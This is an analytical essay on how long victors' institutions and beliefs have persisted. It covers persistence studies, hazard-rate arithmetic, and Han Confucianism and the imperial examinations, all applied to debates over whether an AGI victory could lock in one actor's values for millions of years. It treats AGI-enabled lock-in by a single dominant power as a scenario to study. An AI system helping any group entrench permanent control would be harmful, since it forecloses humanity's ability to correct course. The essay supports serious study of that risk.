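# How long victors' institutions and ideologies have lasted, and what that implies about lock-in after an AI victory

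## What is claimed about victory, persistence and lock-in

The victors of wars, conquests, revolutions and religious contests have often imposed their institutions and beliefs on the people they defeated. Some of these vanished within a generation, and others are still in place. Historians and economists have tried to measure how much survived and for how long. Their findings now also bear on a debate about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the intellectual work that people do. A state, company or small group that controlled AGI before anyone else might gain power that no rival could resist. One question is whether the winner's values would still shape the world in a thousand years, or in a million.

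One view is that victories have always had lasting effects, and that an AI victory could shape what follows at least as much. The philosopher William MacAskill offers the American founders as a possible case in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The liberal values the founders wrote into the Constitution have survived in modified but recognisable form for over 250 years by his count, though the document dates from 1787. If the United States won the race to superhuman AI, those values might last far longer.

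Sceptics argue that the effects of past events have mostly faded. In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad reviews the economic research on long-run effects and concludes that it largely fails to find them. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, the most heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly from the least bombed in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A sceptic can argue that if the effects of events on that scale disappear within decades, an AI victor's influence would disappear too, though perhaps more slowly.

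MacAskill accepts most of the sceptics' account of history but denies that the future must follow the same pattern. He argues that past influence faded for particular reasons, such as rulers dying and being unable to fix their successors' values, and that AI might remove those reasons. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but still ends up in a single slot.

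The bombing studies are weaker evidence about victory than they first appear, because they compare districts within one country. Japan's heavily and lightly bombed cities came under the same occupation and then the same constitution, so any effect of the American victory that was equal across them could not show up in the comparison. Thorstad notes that the atomic bombing ended a major war, and he claims only that many demographic and economic effects that people expected to last did not. He also lists effects that researchers believe did last, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest, but warns that such findings are few and many are disputed.

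### Path dependence, washing out and lock-in

An outcome is path-dependent if it depends on which of several possible events happened earlier. A victory therefore has path-dependent effects only if the world would have turned out differently had the other side won. An event's effects wash out if they fade until the world is about as it would have been without the event.

Philosophers also use "washing out" in two senses unrelated to fading. Thorstad uses it to mean that an action's possible good and bad effects largely cancel when averaged. *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"* (Webb 2021) models forecasts that become noisier the further ahead they reach. An influence can wash out in either sense and still be enormous. Thorstad's example is Rome's sack of Carthage, which changed the course of Western civilisation, though even now it is very hard to tell whether for good or ill.

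The most careful definition of lock-in comes from Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then, and only a much smaller set of outcomes has any non-trivial probability afterwards. The paper defines global value lock-in similarly. Before it happens, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, all of them hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt a value from outside it. *AGI and Lock-in* considers periods of at least millions of years and argues that AGI would make lock-in on that scale feasible, but says much less about whether anyone would bring it about.

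Under MacAskill's definition, society can keep changing after lock-in. He imagines either the United States or China dominating the world after superintelligence arrives. The system of government might change dramatically in either case, but the event could still narrow the range of long-run outcomes. The definition also covers outcomes that people could still change. Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) had defined lock-in as the point at which key aspects of civilisation's future become almost impossible to change, whereas MacAskill's central cases include rulers who could change their minds but never do. This broader definition is vaguer. Nobody has specified how much uncertainty is "notable", and MacAskill accepts that lock-in is basically a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp boundary.

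He sets three conditions for an effect to escape the objection that all effects wash out over time. It must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily not have happened. It must be extremely persistent, by which he means that it should be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan. And it must be predictable in value, so that knowing about it changes how good we should expect the distant future to be.

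Victories can fail on any of these counts. A conquest that only sped up a change already under way is not path-dependent for long, a dynasty that lasted three centuries is not nearly persistent enough, and the sack of Carthage is not predictable in value. This standard is far more demanding than the one historians apply when they call an effect long-lasting.

### What can outlast a victory

A victor can leave behind a state, formal institutions, beliefs and unintended side effects, and some of these can outlast others. The state is the most visible, but it may be short-lived whatever its founders intended. Finnveden and colleagues point out that Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years. Formal institutions such as constitutions, courts and property law can survive the government that set them up, and beliefs can survive both. Spanish rule in Mexico ended in 1821, and most Mexicans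 are still Catholic. As for unintended side effects, slave traders wanted captives, but their trade may also have left distrustful societies behind.

Social scientists call an effect persistent when it can still be measured after the event or institution that caused it has ended. The claim about AI is mainly about the persistence of beliefs. MacAskill considers the survival of values much more important than the survival of any particular regime. So the fall of an empire is not evidence against his view if its creed survived, and a long-lived empire is weak evidence for it if its rulers changed creed. Side effects call for the most caution. Even when they are large and have lasted for centuries, they do not show that a victor can steer the future, because no victor chose them.

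### The arithmetic of decay

*The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, by Christian Tarsney, gives a simple model that can be used to estimate how much of a victory should remain after a given time. (Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future.) Suppose an action puts the world into one state when it would otherwise have been in another. The difference lasts until what Tarsney calls a nullifying event, which either destroys the state the action produced or brings about that same state in the world where the action never happened.

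The possibility that the same outcome would have happened anyway is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace. Suppose a conqueror imposed a law code 500 years ago that is still in force. If the defeated country would have adopted much the same code fifty years later anyway, the conquest made a difference for only fifty years, though it looks like 500 years of influence.

Tarsney assumes that nullifying events arrive at a constant rate, r per year. The chance that none has occurred after t years is then exp(−rt), and the expected effect of the original action shrinks in proportion:

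expected effect after t years = initial effect × exp(−rt)

The half-life, the time in which half the effect disappears, is 0.693/r. Tarsney's model starts a thousand years from now. His worked example is human extinction, but he intends the model to cover political institutions and moral values too. He suspects that r may be significantly higher for these, since a reform is relatively easy to undo, or to achieve later if the first attempt fails.

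If a victory's influence has a half-life of 200 years, its decay rate r is about 0.0035 per year, or one chance in 290 each year that the influence ends. After a thousand years, which is five half-lives, 1/32 of the effect remains, about 3%. As a probability, this means roughly three in a hundred such victories would still be making a difference. After 10,000 years, less than one part in a quadrillion is left. After a million years, the remaining fraction begins with some 1,500 zeros after the decimal point. The influence over all future time adds up to the equivalent of 289 years at full strength (1/r), and 99% of it falls within the first 1,330 years.

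Even with a much longer half-life, the chance of survival eventually falls close to zero. In *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, Schwitzgebel (2023) argues, partly from this compounding of probabilities, that nothing we can do now has a non-negligible expected effect a billion years ahead. In one of his illustrations, a 2% risk of extinction per century gives humanity a 13.3% chance of lasting 10,000 years and about one chance in 10^88 of lasting a million years.

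All of this depends on the rate staying constant, and for many things it does not. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that something ends, given that it has lasted until then. For people it rises with age and for radioactive atoms it is constant. For technologies, according to *The Lindy effect* (2012), it falls in inverse proportion to age. Institutions might follow the same pattern. If the hazard at age t is a/t, where a is a constant, the hazards between age t₀ and age t add up to a × ln(t/t₀), and the chance of surviving from one to the other is

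(t₀/t)^a

With a = 1, an institution that is now 200 years old has a one in two chance of reaching 400 and a one in five chance of reaching 1,000. The chance of reaching a given age halves each time that age doubles.

The value of a matters greatly over long spans. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien civilisations might last, assumes that expected remaining life is proportional to present age. Its derivation implies that a = 2 if something will on average last as long again, and a = 1 if it has even odds of doing so. The 200-year-old institution's chance of reaching a million years of age is one in 5,000 if a = 1 and one in 25 million if a = 2.

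The table compares three hazards for an institution that is 200 years old today. The third starts at the same yearly rate as the constant hazard and then halves every 200 years.

| Hazard rate | Survives 200 more years | Survives 1,000 more years | Survives a million more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, with a half-life of 200 years | 50% | 3% | effectively zero |
| Falling as 1/age | 50% | 17% | 0.02% |
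| Halving every 200 years | 61% | 38% | 37% |

Only the last row levels off. A hazard of a/t also approaches zero, but so slowly that the total risk grows without limit and the probability of survival still approaches zero. Permanence is possible only if the hazard falls fast enough that the total future risk is finite.

We should not infer such a decline from an institution's age alone. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* criticises the rule that corresponds to a = 1, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had proposed. When Gott was 46.3 years old, the rule would have given him a one-in-three chance of living past 139. We know how long people usually live, and where we have similar knowledge about dynasties or constitutions, we should use it.

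Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that older things can have longer expected futures even when every hazard is constant, as long as we are unsure which hazard applies. In a group with equal numbers of fragile institutions with a half-life of 50 years and sturdy ones with a half-life of 500, nearly all the fragile ones are gone after five centuries. The group's yearly death rate has then dropped from about 0.76% to 0.14%, even though no single institution has become safer. The rate stops falling when it reaches that of the sturdiest members, and the decay is exponential from then on.

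Lasting for centuries does not show that an institution is permanent. An institution with a half-life of only 460 years has a 5% chance of lasting 2,000, so a large enough group of institutions would probably include a few that old even if none were permanent. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution's combined risk of ending from all causes would have to average less than one in 1.4 million per year. No historical record is long enough to show a rate that low directly.

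History can supply a list of the causes that ended earlier victors' influence. The dispute over AI is about whether the risk from every one of them could be reduced to nearly zero. Even a small remaining risk would be enough to undo the victory over a long period. With a constant risk of one in 100,000 per year, the chance of lasting a million years is about one in 22,000.

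## How long-run persistence is measured and why the results are disputed

To estimate how quickly a victory's influence fades, researchers first have to detect it, often centuries after the victor has gone. Most recent attempts are by economists and political scientists, who call them persistence studies. The political scientists Alexandra Cirone and Tom Pepinsky describe their review of this work in Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*. They looked for studies of causal effects that operate over a decade or more and help explain why places differ. Of the studies they found in leading journals between 2000 and 2021, half concerned effects over decades, 47% concerned effects over centuries, and a few claimed effects over millennia.

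### From a past event to a present difference

A persistence study begins with an event that affected some places more than others, such as a conquest that stopped halfway across a region. The researcher looks for some part of that variation that was close to accidental. This is the hardest step, because conquerors chose what to conquer. If they took the richest valleys and those valleys are still rich, the soil may explain both the conquest and the wealth today. Next the researcher compares the places as they are now, usually with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with exposure to the event among places with similar measured characteristics. If a difference shows up, the researcher still has to explain how it lasted, perhaps through a surviving law or what parents taught their children.

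A border comparison is one way to find near-accidental variation. Suppose two kings divided a plain in 1700 by drawing a straight line on a map. Only the northern king made every village run a common granary, and both kingdoms vanished in 1850. Today 40% of northern villagers belong to a cooperative, compared with 15% of southern villagers. Much of that gap might come from climate, since the north is wetter, so the researcher looks at how membership changes with distance from the old line. Membership falls gradually from 50% in the far north to 30% just north of the line, drops to 22% just south of it, and falls gradually to 8% in the far south. Rainfall does not change abruptly at a line drawn on a map, so the researcher attributes the 8-point drop there to the northern king's rule.

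That inference fails if the kings drew their line along a river, or if cooperative people later moved north. Researchers can check for some of this by comparing soils and pre-1700 wealth on the two sides. The method cannot detect influence that crossed the line. If southern villages had copied the granaries, the drop would be smaller even though the northern king had changed more lives.

Where there is no useful border, researchers may use an instrumental variable, which is something that changed how strongly a place was exposed to the supposed cause but could not have affected the outcome in any other way. In *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, the economic historians Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) discuss an example from *Bowling for Fascism*, a 2017 study of whether a dense network of clubs helped the Nazi Party recruit members. Some third factor might have made both clubs and Nazi recruits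 common in the same towns in the 1920s, so the study relied on the part of 1920s club density that could be predicted from the clubs of the 1860s, which had nothing to do with Nazism. However, towns with many clubs in the 1860s may also have differed in religion or politics, and those differences could have affected Nazi recruitment independently of clubs, which would make the instrument invalid.

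Studies of immigrants' children help show how persistence is transmitted. The children grow up under the same laws and in the same economy, but their parents come from different countries. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth cite Fernández and Fogli's finding that the fertility of immigrants' children still reflects fertility rates in the country their parents left. The old country's laws cannot explain that directly, so the families must have brought something with them. It may have been a belief, but parents also pass on money, schooling and genes.

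### Medieval pogroms and antisemitism in the 1920s and 1930s

Voigtländer and Voth's 2012 study spans nearly 600 years and is among the most disputed in the field. It examines hatred rather than victory, but studies of conquests use similar methods and face similar objections.

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348–50, people accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and many towns murdered their Jewish communities. Other towns left theirs unharmed. Voigtländer and Voth treated a plague-era pogrom as a sign of strong local antisemitism. They found 325 towns with a documented medieval Jewish community, clear information on what happened during the plague, and Jewish residents again in interwar Germany. Of these, 235 had seen a pogrom. The two groups of towns differed on all six of the study's measures of modern antisemitism:

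| Outcome | Towns with a pogrom in 1348–50 | Towns without |
|---|---|---|
| Violent attack on Jews in the 1920s | 8.2% of towns | 1.1% of towns |
| Nazi vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Vote in May 1924 for the DVFP, an antisemitic party | 8.4% | 7.2% |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Letters in the Nazi paper *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 inhabitants | 0.86 | 0.59 |
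| Synagogue damaged or destroyed in 1938 | 93.8% of towns | 79.1% of towns |

The authors prefer the 1928 election to later ones because the Nazi Party later toned down its antisemitism to attract middle-class support. Five of the six differences, all but the one in the 1924 vote, remained statistically significant after the authors adjusted for a town's population and its shares of Jews and Protestants. All six were significant when they matched towns with nearby towns that had the opposite history, typically about 20 miles away.

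The most striking ratio, for attacks in the 1920s, is the least secure because so few towns had one. Among towns with data for that decade, attacks occurred in 19 of the 232 with a medieval pogrom and 1 of the 88 without. If one more of those 88 towns had had an attack, the ratio would have fallen from about seven to under four. The Nazi vote share was 1.3 percentage points higher in the pogrom towns, a gap equal to nearly half the party's share in the other towns, but about 96% of voters in the pogrom towns still chose another party.

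Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550, so if the hatred persisted, it persisted for long periods in places with no Jews. Voigtländer and Voth point out that most of the towns were small and received few outsiders, and that some deliberately commemorated past attacks on Jews. Deggendorf, in Bavaria, celebrated its 1337 attack every year until 1968. The link between medieval and modern antisemitism was weaker in the Hanseatic trading cities of the north and in towns that grew quickly after 1750, as we would expect if trade and newcomers weaken local traditions.

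Guinnane and Hoffman reanalysed the data and found little firm evidence of an enduring culture of antisemitism. They first checked whether a few unusual towns explained the 1928 vote result. An ordinary regression estimates averages, which extreme values can distort. When they estimated the difference at the median instead, it shrank from 1.4 percentage points to 0.3 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Of the 16 most extreme towns, 14 were in Bavaria, and without Bavaria the effect disappeared. The result for deportations was no longer statistically significant when they dropped a control variable they considered redundant, although the estimate barely changed and only its margin of error grew.

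They also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where the theory predicts none. In 1924, the towns with medieval pogroms gave about 1.1 percentage points more of their vote to the DDP, a liberal party with strong Jewish support. Inherited antisemitism should not have raised the DDP's vote. But the placebo result is fragile, since it too loses significance in a median regression.

Guinnane and Hoffman think a coincidence explains the Bavarian pattern. Rulers taxed Jewish communities and often had reason to defend them, so a pogrom required a failure of protection as well as hatred. In Regensburg the mayor, council and leading citizens together stopped the attackers. Elsewhere in what is now Bavaria, power was so divided after the duke's death in 1347 that often no single authority could do the same. Nearly six centuries later, Hitler happened to have started his career in Bavaria,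 and his party had its best-organised offices there.

This explanation has to account for why, within Bavaria, the towns with pogroms voted more heavily for the Nazis. A coincidence about Bavaria as a whole would not be enough, because Bavarian towns were no more likely than others to have had a pogrom (71%, against 72% overall). The argument therefore rests largely on Franconia, a region of northern Bavaria that contained 10 of the 14 Bavarian outliers. Authority there was especially fragmented in 1349, and the Nazi organisation was especially strong in the 1920s. This account is plausible, but it was fitted to the data after the fact. The median test is not decisive either, because if old hatreds resurfaced in only a minority of towns, the typical town would show no effect and the outliers would be the evidence of persistence.

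Voigtländer and Voth argued in their *Response to Guinnane and Hoffman* (2022) that the criticisms concern small subsets of their results and depend on ad hoc, restrictive methods. Guinnane and Hoffman object that this reply ignored most of their points. Joseph Francis separately used large language models to recode the historical sources and called the findings fragile. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* (2026), Voigtländer and Voth report that even with his coding the effects are similar in size and most of the individual outcomes remain significant. This answers the charge of doubtful coding well, but it does not settle the argument about Bavaria.

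### Spatial correlation

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, raised a problem that affects almost any comparison of places, however good the history behind it. Researchers usually judge a result by its t statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is. If there is no real effect and the observations are independent, the t statistic falls beyond 2 in either direction about 5% of the time, and beyond 4 almost never. Persistence studies routinely report values of 4 or 5, which looked far too large to come from luck or from massaging the data.

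But neighbouring towns are not independent observations. Kelly asks us to imagine a map on which height represents income. Rich towns tend to lie near other rich towns, so the map has rolling hills rather than isolated spikes. A map of medieval heresy trials would have rolling hills too. If we lay one map over the other, the peaks of one will often fall on the peaks or valleys of the other by chance, and a regression will then count every town in the overlap as separate evidence that heresy trials and income are related.

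He measured how much this matters by scattering 200 imaginary towns over a square and comparing pairs of unrelated random patterns. When the correlation between towns faded over three tenths of the square's width, nearly half the comparisons gave a t statistic above 2 and a quarter gave one above 3. Real towns cluster, which makes these false positives more common. When he used the locations of interwar German towns and patterns in which the correlation faded over about 300 kilometres, almost a quarter of comparisons gave a t statistic above 5.

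Kelly then took 27 persistence studies from four leading economics journals and replaced the historical variable in each with artificial noise that had a similar spatial pattern. In most of the studies, the noise often fitted the modern outcome better than the real historical variable did. When he replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable often still appeared to explain it. Only about a quarter of the results were robust.

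He had tested each paper's simplest regression, without control variables, so a defender could object that the fuller analyses might do better. A reworked paper with the same title, *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (Conley and Kelly, 2024), tested a regression with the full set of controls from each of 30 studies. Adding controls for broad geographical trends was enough to make ten of them lose significance, including well-known studies of settler mortality and of forced labour in colonial Peru. This step did not affect the pogrom study.

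Their full procedure is stricter. It subtracts a flexible surface from the map to remove broad regional highs and lows, then divides the map into a few big blocks, usually four. It treats the blocks, rather than the towns, as the independent pieces of evidence. Only 2 of the 30 studies remained significant at the 5% level. The pogrom study came close, with a p-value of 0.07, meaning that if the pogroms had no effect, a result at least this strong would appear 7% of the time. The study linking the African slave trade to low trust, one of the lasting effects that Thorstad lists, had a p-value of 0.58.

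Cirone and Pepinsky point out in Broadstreet that many persistence papers do correct for spatial correlation. Conley and Kelly tested whether the methods in use were good enough by running the studies' own procedures on noise. With a sound procedure, noise should appear significant about 5% of the time. In 21 of the 24 studies they could test this way, the rate was above 10%.

A better defence is that failing the stricter test does not refute a study. With only four blocks, a t statistic has to exceed 3.2 to count as significant, and many real effects would fall short. Conley and Kelly agree, writing that history's legacies may be overwhelming or trivial and "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". If none of the 30 effects were real and nobody had selected the studies for their results, about 15 of their p-values should be above 0.5, but only 5 are. Either some of the effects are real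 or the journals had already selected the strongest coincidences.

### Publication bias and the missing centuries

The second possibility is serious because a strong link between the distant past and the present makes an exciting paper, and the absence of a link usually does not. Spatial correlation makes this selection more dangerous. In a simulation that Conley and Kelly describe as empirically realistic, 8% of comparisons between unrelated patterns gave t statistics above 4. If a dozen researchers each tested a different historical variable that had no effect, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them got such a result, and those who didn't might never publish.

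Selection also biases estimates of how long victories last, even when every published effect is real. Researchers rarely write persistence studies about effects that had vanished by the time anyone looked, so the published cases overrepresent effects that survived. Averaging their durations would greatly overstate how long the effects of a typical conquest or persecution last.

Most of these studies also measure only the beginning and end of the period. Between the Black Death and the Weimar Republic, German towns went through the Reformation, the expulsion of most remaining Jews, their return, and their legal emancipation. Anti-Jewish riots spread across many cities in 1819. Voigtländer and Voth recount that antisemitic parties won significant shares of the vote by the 1890s but had dwindled almost to nothing by 1914. A correlation between antisemitism in 1349 and in 1928 is compatible with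 hatred that parents handed down steadily, with hatred that died out and later revived for new reasons, and with no inheritance at all. Evidence from the years between could help distinguish these explanations. It is also needed to estimate a decay rate, because a single later measurement can't show whether the effect was still fading or had levelled off long before.

Adding intermediate events to the regression can correct one error but introduce another. Cirone and Pepinsky describe this in Broadstreet as a "tragic tradeoff". Suppose a medieval event made some towns more likely to turn Protestant, and Protestants later voted differently. A researcher who adjusts for religion removes part of the effect under study. But if Protestantism spread for unrelated reasons and happened to take hold in the same towns, a researcher who doesn't adjust for religion will attribute the Reformation's effect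 to the medieval event. To choose correctly, the researcher has to know how the towns became Protestant, which requires historical research.

### How large the effects are

The researcher Jaime Sevilla reviewed seven persistence papers to help MacAskill decide whether a forthcoming book could rely on them. He expected the results to be mistaken but reluctantly came to believe in a small amount of persistence. The natural experiments and the studies of immigrants' children persuaded him most. He advised against relying on the pogrom study because its results were not statistically significant once he corrected for the number of hypotheses it tested.

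Sevilla also roughly estimated the typical effect in standard deviations (a measure of how widely places are spread around their average). In the correlational results, places with one standard deviation more exposure to a past event differed today by an average of about 0.28 standard deviations. The average was 0.11 in the results from natural experiments, which are better evidence of causation. He called both averages naive, and they also reflect any bias in which papers were published.

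An effect of 0.11 is hard to see without statistics. Suppose trust is measured on a scale with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and a past event lowered it by the pooled effect of 0.11. A place with one standard deviation more exposure to the event would then score about one point lower. If scores follow a bell curve, the more exposed of two places that differ by this much in exposure would have the lower trust about 53% of the time. In a simple model, exposure would account for only about 1% of the variation in trust between places. A one-point difference across a whole continent could still matter a great deal, but it would be of little use for predicting trust in a particular town.

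The figure of 0.11 relates the size of a past event, such as the number of people that slavers took, to the size of a present-day outcome, such as trust. It is not the share of an original effect that has survived, so it cannot support Sevilla's suggestion that at most a tenth of a deliberate cultural change would persist. If the slave trade lowered trust by 0.11 standard deviations at the time, none of the effect has faded, but if it lowered trust by a full standard deviation, 89% has. We would need a measurement from the period itself to know, and usually there is none. Sevilla found no clear pattern in the seven papers as to whether effects shrink, hold steady or grow.

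As in the bombing studies, a persistence study can also find a small effect when the influence was very large but reached every place equally. A comparison of European regions that have all been Christian for a thousand years would miss most of what Christianity changed. When a victor's beliefs spread more completely, there is less variation between places for a study to detect.

The outcomes in all seven papers were also unintended side effects, which reveal little about what a victor can achieve on purpose.

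## China: state Confucianism under the Han and the Communist revolution

China has had two victors who tried to change both what people believed and who held power. In 221 BC the state of Qin conquered the last of its rivals and then tried to suppress competing schools of thought. In 1949 the Communist Party won a civil war and then attacked the old landed and educated families. Neither programme survived for long in its original form. Confucianism lasted much longer, though no army had conquered China in its name. It owed its position to the patronage of later dynasties, and MacAskill uses it as one of his main historical examples of lock-in.

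### The contest of the schools

During the Warring States period, which lasted about two and a half centuries and ended in 221 BC, rival kingdoms fought over what is now northern and central China, and thinkers competed for the attention of their rulers. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) describes four schools. Confucians, followers of Confucius (551–479 BC), believed that lifelong self-cultivation and correct ritual could turn a person into a sage, and that people owed special loyalty to their parents, family and ruler. Under Confucian legal principles, a son who beat his father committed a serious crime, but a father who beat his son did not. Mohists wanted people to care for everyone impartially. They condemned luxury and nepotism, and some of them formed militias to protect weaker cities. Daoists thought it foolish to try to control the world with fixed social rules. Legalists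 believed that people were naturally selfish and that a state needed heavy punishments, a wealthy government and a strong army.

The political theorist Daniel Bell notes that Han Fei, the best-known Legalist writer, called Confucians "vermin" and advocated that rulers kill them. Qin had reorganised itself on Legalist lines in the fourth century BC. After the conquest its king took the title of First Emperor, replaced hereditary lords with appointed officials, and standardised the script, weights and measures. In 213 BC he ordered the burning of most privately owned works of history and philosophy. The Legalists seemed to have won completely, but the emperor died in 210 BC, rebellions broke out the next year, and the dynasty collapsed about 15 years after the conquest.

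The Han dynasty, which replaced the Qin and lasted about 400 years, kept much of Qin's administration, including its appointed officials and detailed written laws, but gradually stopped using Legalism to justify its power. In the traditional account, Emperor Wu (reigned 141 to 87 BC) completed the Confucian victory. He gave court posts to specialists in five classical texts that Confucians revered, and he founded an academy to train future officials in them. Qin's way of running a state therefore outlived the dynasty by some two thousand years, while Legalism lost official respect within about a century.

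### How examinations kept people studying Confucius

Confucian learning lasted partly because it led to government jobs. Under the Han, local officials nominated men of talent or good character, who then sat an examination in the capital. After the Han fell in AD 220 the country broke up, and for the next few centuries family background mattered more than examinations. The Sui dynasty revived the examinations when it reunified China in the late sixth century, and in 622 its successor, the Tang, opened them to most men. Under the Song (960–1279) this system, the *keju*, acquired several levels and strict regional quotas, and it lasted until 1905.

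Huang's *The Exam that Broke Society* (2023) describes the *keju* examinations as sheer memorisation, mainly of the Confucian classics, which ran to some 400,000 characters. An ambitious family had good reason to put its sons through years of this whether or not it cared about Confucius's ethics. Rulers also had reason to keep the examinations, because a wide pool of candidates made each official easier to replace and therefore more dependent on the throne. They punished people who undermined the system. Palladium's *When Elite Persistence Improves Society* (2022) recounts that in 1781 the emperor executed 56 officials in Gansu province for selling fake examination certificates.

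Nobody seems to have planned this. The main histories of the Tang describe other reforms and the quarrels over them in detail but do not mention the decision of 622. Its political effects took about a century to appear, and by then rulers and candidates relied on the system.

State Confucianism also survived foreign conquest. The examinations lapsed under Kublai Khan, whose Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279, but his successors revived them. The Manchus, who took Beijing in 1644, kept them from the start. The slides for Chen, Kung and Ma's *Cultural Legacies of China's Imperial Exam System* quote Bertrand Russell's view that the examinations had helped with "the preservation of Chinese civilization in spite of barbarian conquest". The victors, or at least their governments, adopted the losing side's doctrine because a small conquering army could not tax and administer China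 without the country's literate officials.

After a series of defeats by European powers and Japan, the court abolished the examinations in 1905 to push students towards modern schools, and the last dynasty fell in 1912. In 1800 the *keju* was almost 1,200 years old. If an institution has even odds of doubling its age, the *keju* could have been expected to last at least that long again with a probability of one half, but it lasted only 105 more years. One case can't refute a rule that only gives odds, but it shows that a long record may be a poor guide to an institution's future when the conditions that protected it change.

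### Early plasticity, later rigidity

MacAskill calls the pattern in this history "early plasticity, later rigidity". He compares a culture to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape in many ways until it cools. During the Warring States period, Chinese philosophy could have developed in any of several directions. By the Song dynasty, ideological change was still possible but much harder. *What We Owe the Future* adds that people from "Confucian heritage" countries still hold distinctively Confucian views about what matters in life and how children should behave. MacAskill believes that the whole world is now in a plastic period, with many moral views competing, and that technology could end it.

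The Chinese case supports this only if another school could have won the contest and the winning doctrine then stayed recognisably the same.

The contest may not have been very open. *Long-Term Influence and Movement Growth*, a pair of short case studies for the Forethought Foundation, points out that Mohist views were unlikely to appeal to contemporary rulers. If emperors were always going to favour a doctrine that praised obedience to fathers and sovereigns, Confucianism or something close to it would probably have won eventually. The research took only about 16 hours per case, and it concludes that we can rarely be very confident that a particular event changed the course of history. A commenter replied that the contrast between the schools was overdrawn, since Mozi, the founder of Mohism, recommended loving other people's parents as the best way to get them to love one's own. If so, a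 later dynasty might have adapted Mohism to its needs too.

Historians of the Han also doubt that Emperor Wu settled the matter. Liang Cai argues in *Witchcraft and the Rise of the First Confucian Empire* (2014) that Confucians were a powerless minority in his government. In her account, they rose only after a witchcraft scandal in the last years of his reign destroyed established families and opened their posts. Michael Nylan questions whether there was a Confucian party that could have won. The Han word *ru*, usually translated as "Confucian", covered classically educated people with quite varied opinions. The classics had belonged to educated people in general before Confucians claimed them.

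Cai's revision helps MacAskill's case because it makes the outcome look more accidental than the traditional account does. Without the scandal, a different group might have gone on governing. But Nylan's revision complicates his case, because it makes it harder to say what had been locked in.

### How much of the doctrine stayed the same

Later emperors taught Confucian virtue but governed with penal codes and bureaucratic controls like those of the Legalists. Engelsberg Ideas' *Gazing back to see China's future* traces much of China's political history to both Confucianism and Legalism. Confucians hoped that an exemplary ruler would inspire people to accept their place in society, while Legalists relied on rewards, punishments and officials. Bell thinks combining the two is possible and desirable in China today.

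The imperial version may also have left out the teaching of Confucius and his follower Mencius that sovereigns had a duty to satisfy the needs of their people. *The Inception and Displacement of Confucianism* considers whether the autocratic empires distorted this message, but warns that modern readers may be too quick to think so because they would like Confucius to have been a democrat. Some rulers, though, clearly found parts of the doctrine inconvenient. In 1394 the founder of the Ming dynasty had a scholar cut 85 passages from the *Mencius*, many of which limited a ruler's authority. The full text later came back into use, so the censorship failed, but for a time candidates could prepare for office from the censored version.

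Buddhism was a more serious rival. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang calls the centuries of division between the Han and the Sui China's "European moment". No government then controlled the whole country for long, and Buddhism spread widely. Emperor Wu of the Liang dynasty, who ruled in the south from 502 to 549, was one of its most generous patrons. Courts still used classical learning, but an observer in 550 could reasonably have concluded that the effects of the Confucian victory under the Han were fading.

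Confucianism recovered in a changed form. Song thinkers answered Buddhism with a new account of the universe and human nature, which Western scholars call Neo-Confucianism. Its most influential teacher, Zhu Xi (1130–1200), moved the emphasis from the five classics to four shorter books. The government banned his teaching as "false learning" in the 1190s, but in 1313 the Mongol dynasty made his commentaries the standard for the examinations, and they remained so until 1905.

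This chronology fits poorly with the claim that Confucianism had become fixed by the Song, when its content was still changing a great deal. How long it lasted depends on what we count. The name and the prestige of the classics had lasted about two thousand years by 1905, with a weak period in the middle. The fixed interpretation of the classics that exam candidates had to learn lasted just under six hundred years. Respect for parents probably changed least, and it may have needed the least help from the state, since parents had their own reasons to teach it.

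### Schliesser's criticism

In *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, the philosopher Schliesser (2022) objects to the argument MacAskill builds on the history of the Han, though he does not dispute the history itself. He says MacAskill never offers a way to measure how plastic a society is, so we cannot check the claim that the present is unusually plastic. Elsewhere in his book, MacAskill writes of a single global culture, which sounds more like a society that has already become rigid.

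Schliesser also points out that the great age of Chinese philosophy was the age of the Warring States. He sees a similar mixture of constant war, political division and new ideas in Renaissance Italy. He thinks the absence of an empire helps to protect variety of values, though he does not think such variety requires war. MacAskill should therefore pay more attention to institutions and less to technology. Writing let ideas influence people for thousands of years, as MacAskill says, but it also let people record many more ideas.

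The history of the examinations supports Schliesser on this point. Chinese philosophers had writing both in the Warring States period and under the Song, but by the Song they lived in a large empire that rewarded one body of learning. A thinker who lost favour could no longer simply move to a neighbouring king's court, as Confucius had done. Competition from other states also finally ended the examinations.

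Schliesser is less convincing on AI. He argues that lock-in through AGI depends on near world peace, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume that the holders of most of the world's economic and military power agree to set up a lasting institution. But a single victor with no rivals left might also meet that condition, and Schliesser himself expects that kind of empire to reduce variety. His account of institutions explains why China became more rigid after unification, so it gives no reason to expect a unified world to stay open to change.

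### Examination success and schooling today

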